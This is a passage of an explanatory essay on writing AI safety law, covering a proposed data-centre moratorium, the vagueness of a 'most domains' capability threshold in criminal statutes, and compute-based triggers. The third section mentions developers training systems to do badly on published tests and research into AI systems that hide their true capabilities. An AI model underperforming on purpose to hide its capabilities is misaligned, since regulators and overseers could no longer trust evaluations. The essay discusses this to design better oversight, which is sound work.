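An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of AI data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the 2025 Statement's demand among the reasons for the ban. The ban would last until Congress passed an AI safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data …*, a post on the EA Forum. Compliance would be easy to check because inspectors can see a data centre from the road,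 but the bill would also stop centres meant for harmless uses and leave companies free to train more capable models in the centres they already have.

### Numbers in a statute

A criminal ban needs more precision than a petition. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids. They also tend to favour the defendant when a criminal law's meaning remains in real doubt. A developer whose machine beats people in 55 per cent of domains would argue that "most" means a large majority, and the court might agree. Legislators who choose a loose word to cover more systems could therefore narrow the law.

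Replacing "most" with "more than 50 per cent" would settle the argument over that word, but a court would still have to decide which domains to count, how to weight them and which humans to compare against. Any of these choices could change the verdict. OpenAI and Microsoft had the same trouble with AGI in their contract and eventually chose fixed dates. A legislature can't do that, because it doesn't know when a dangerous system will arrive.

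An agency could still fix the other inputs before anyone tests a system. It could publish a list of tasks with their weights and a human score for each, then state the share a system must reach. Developers would know the threshold, but they could also train a system to do badly on the published tasks, so the agency would need to check the results against a secret set of similar tasks. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill already provides for classified tests and for research into AI systems that hide their true capabilities.

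A threshold for computing power is easier to write into law and enforce, so it makes sense as the first trigger. A developer who expects to cross it would have to notify the government and accept tests during training, when there is still time to stop. Permission to continue training could then depend on tests for particular dangerous abilities. Under such a law, "most domains" could remain in the statement of purpose, where disagreement about its meaning would not affect anyone's criminal liability.
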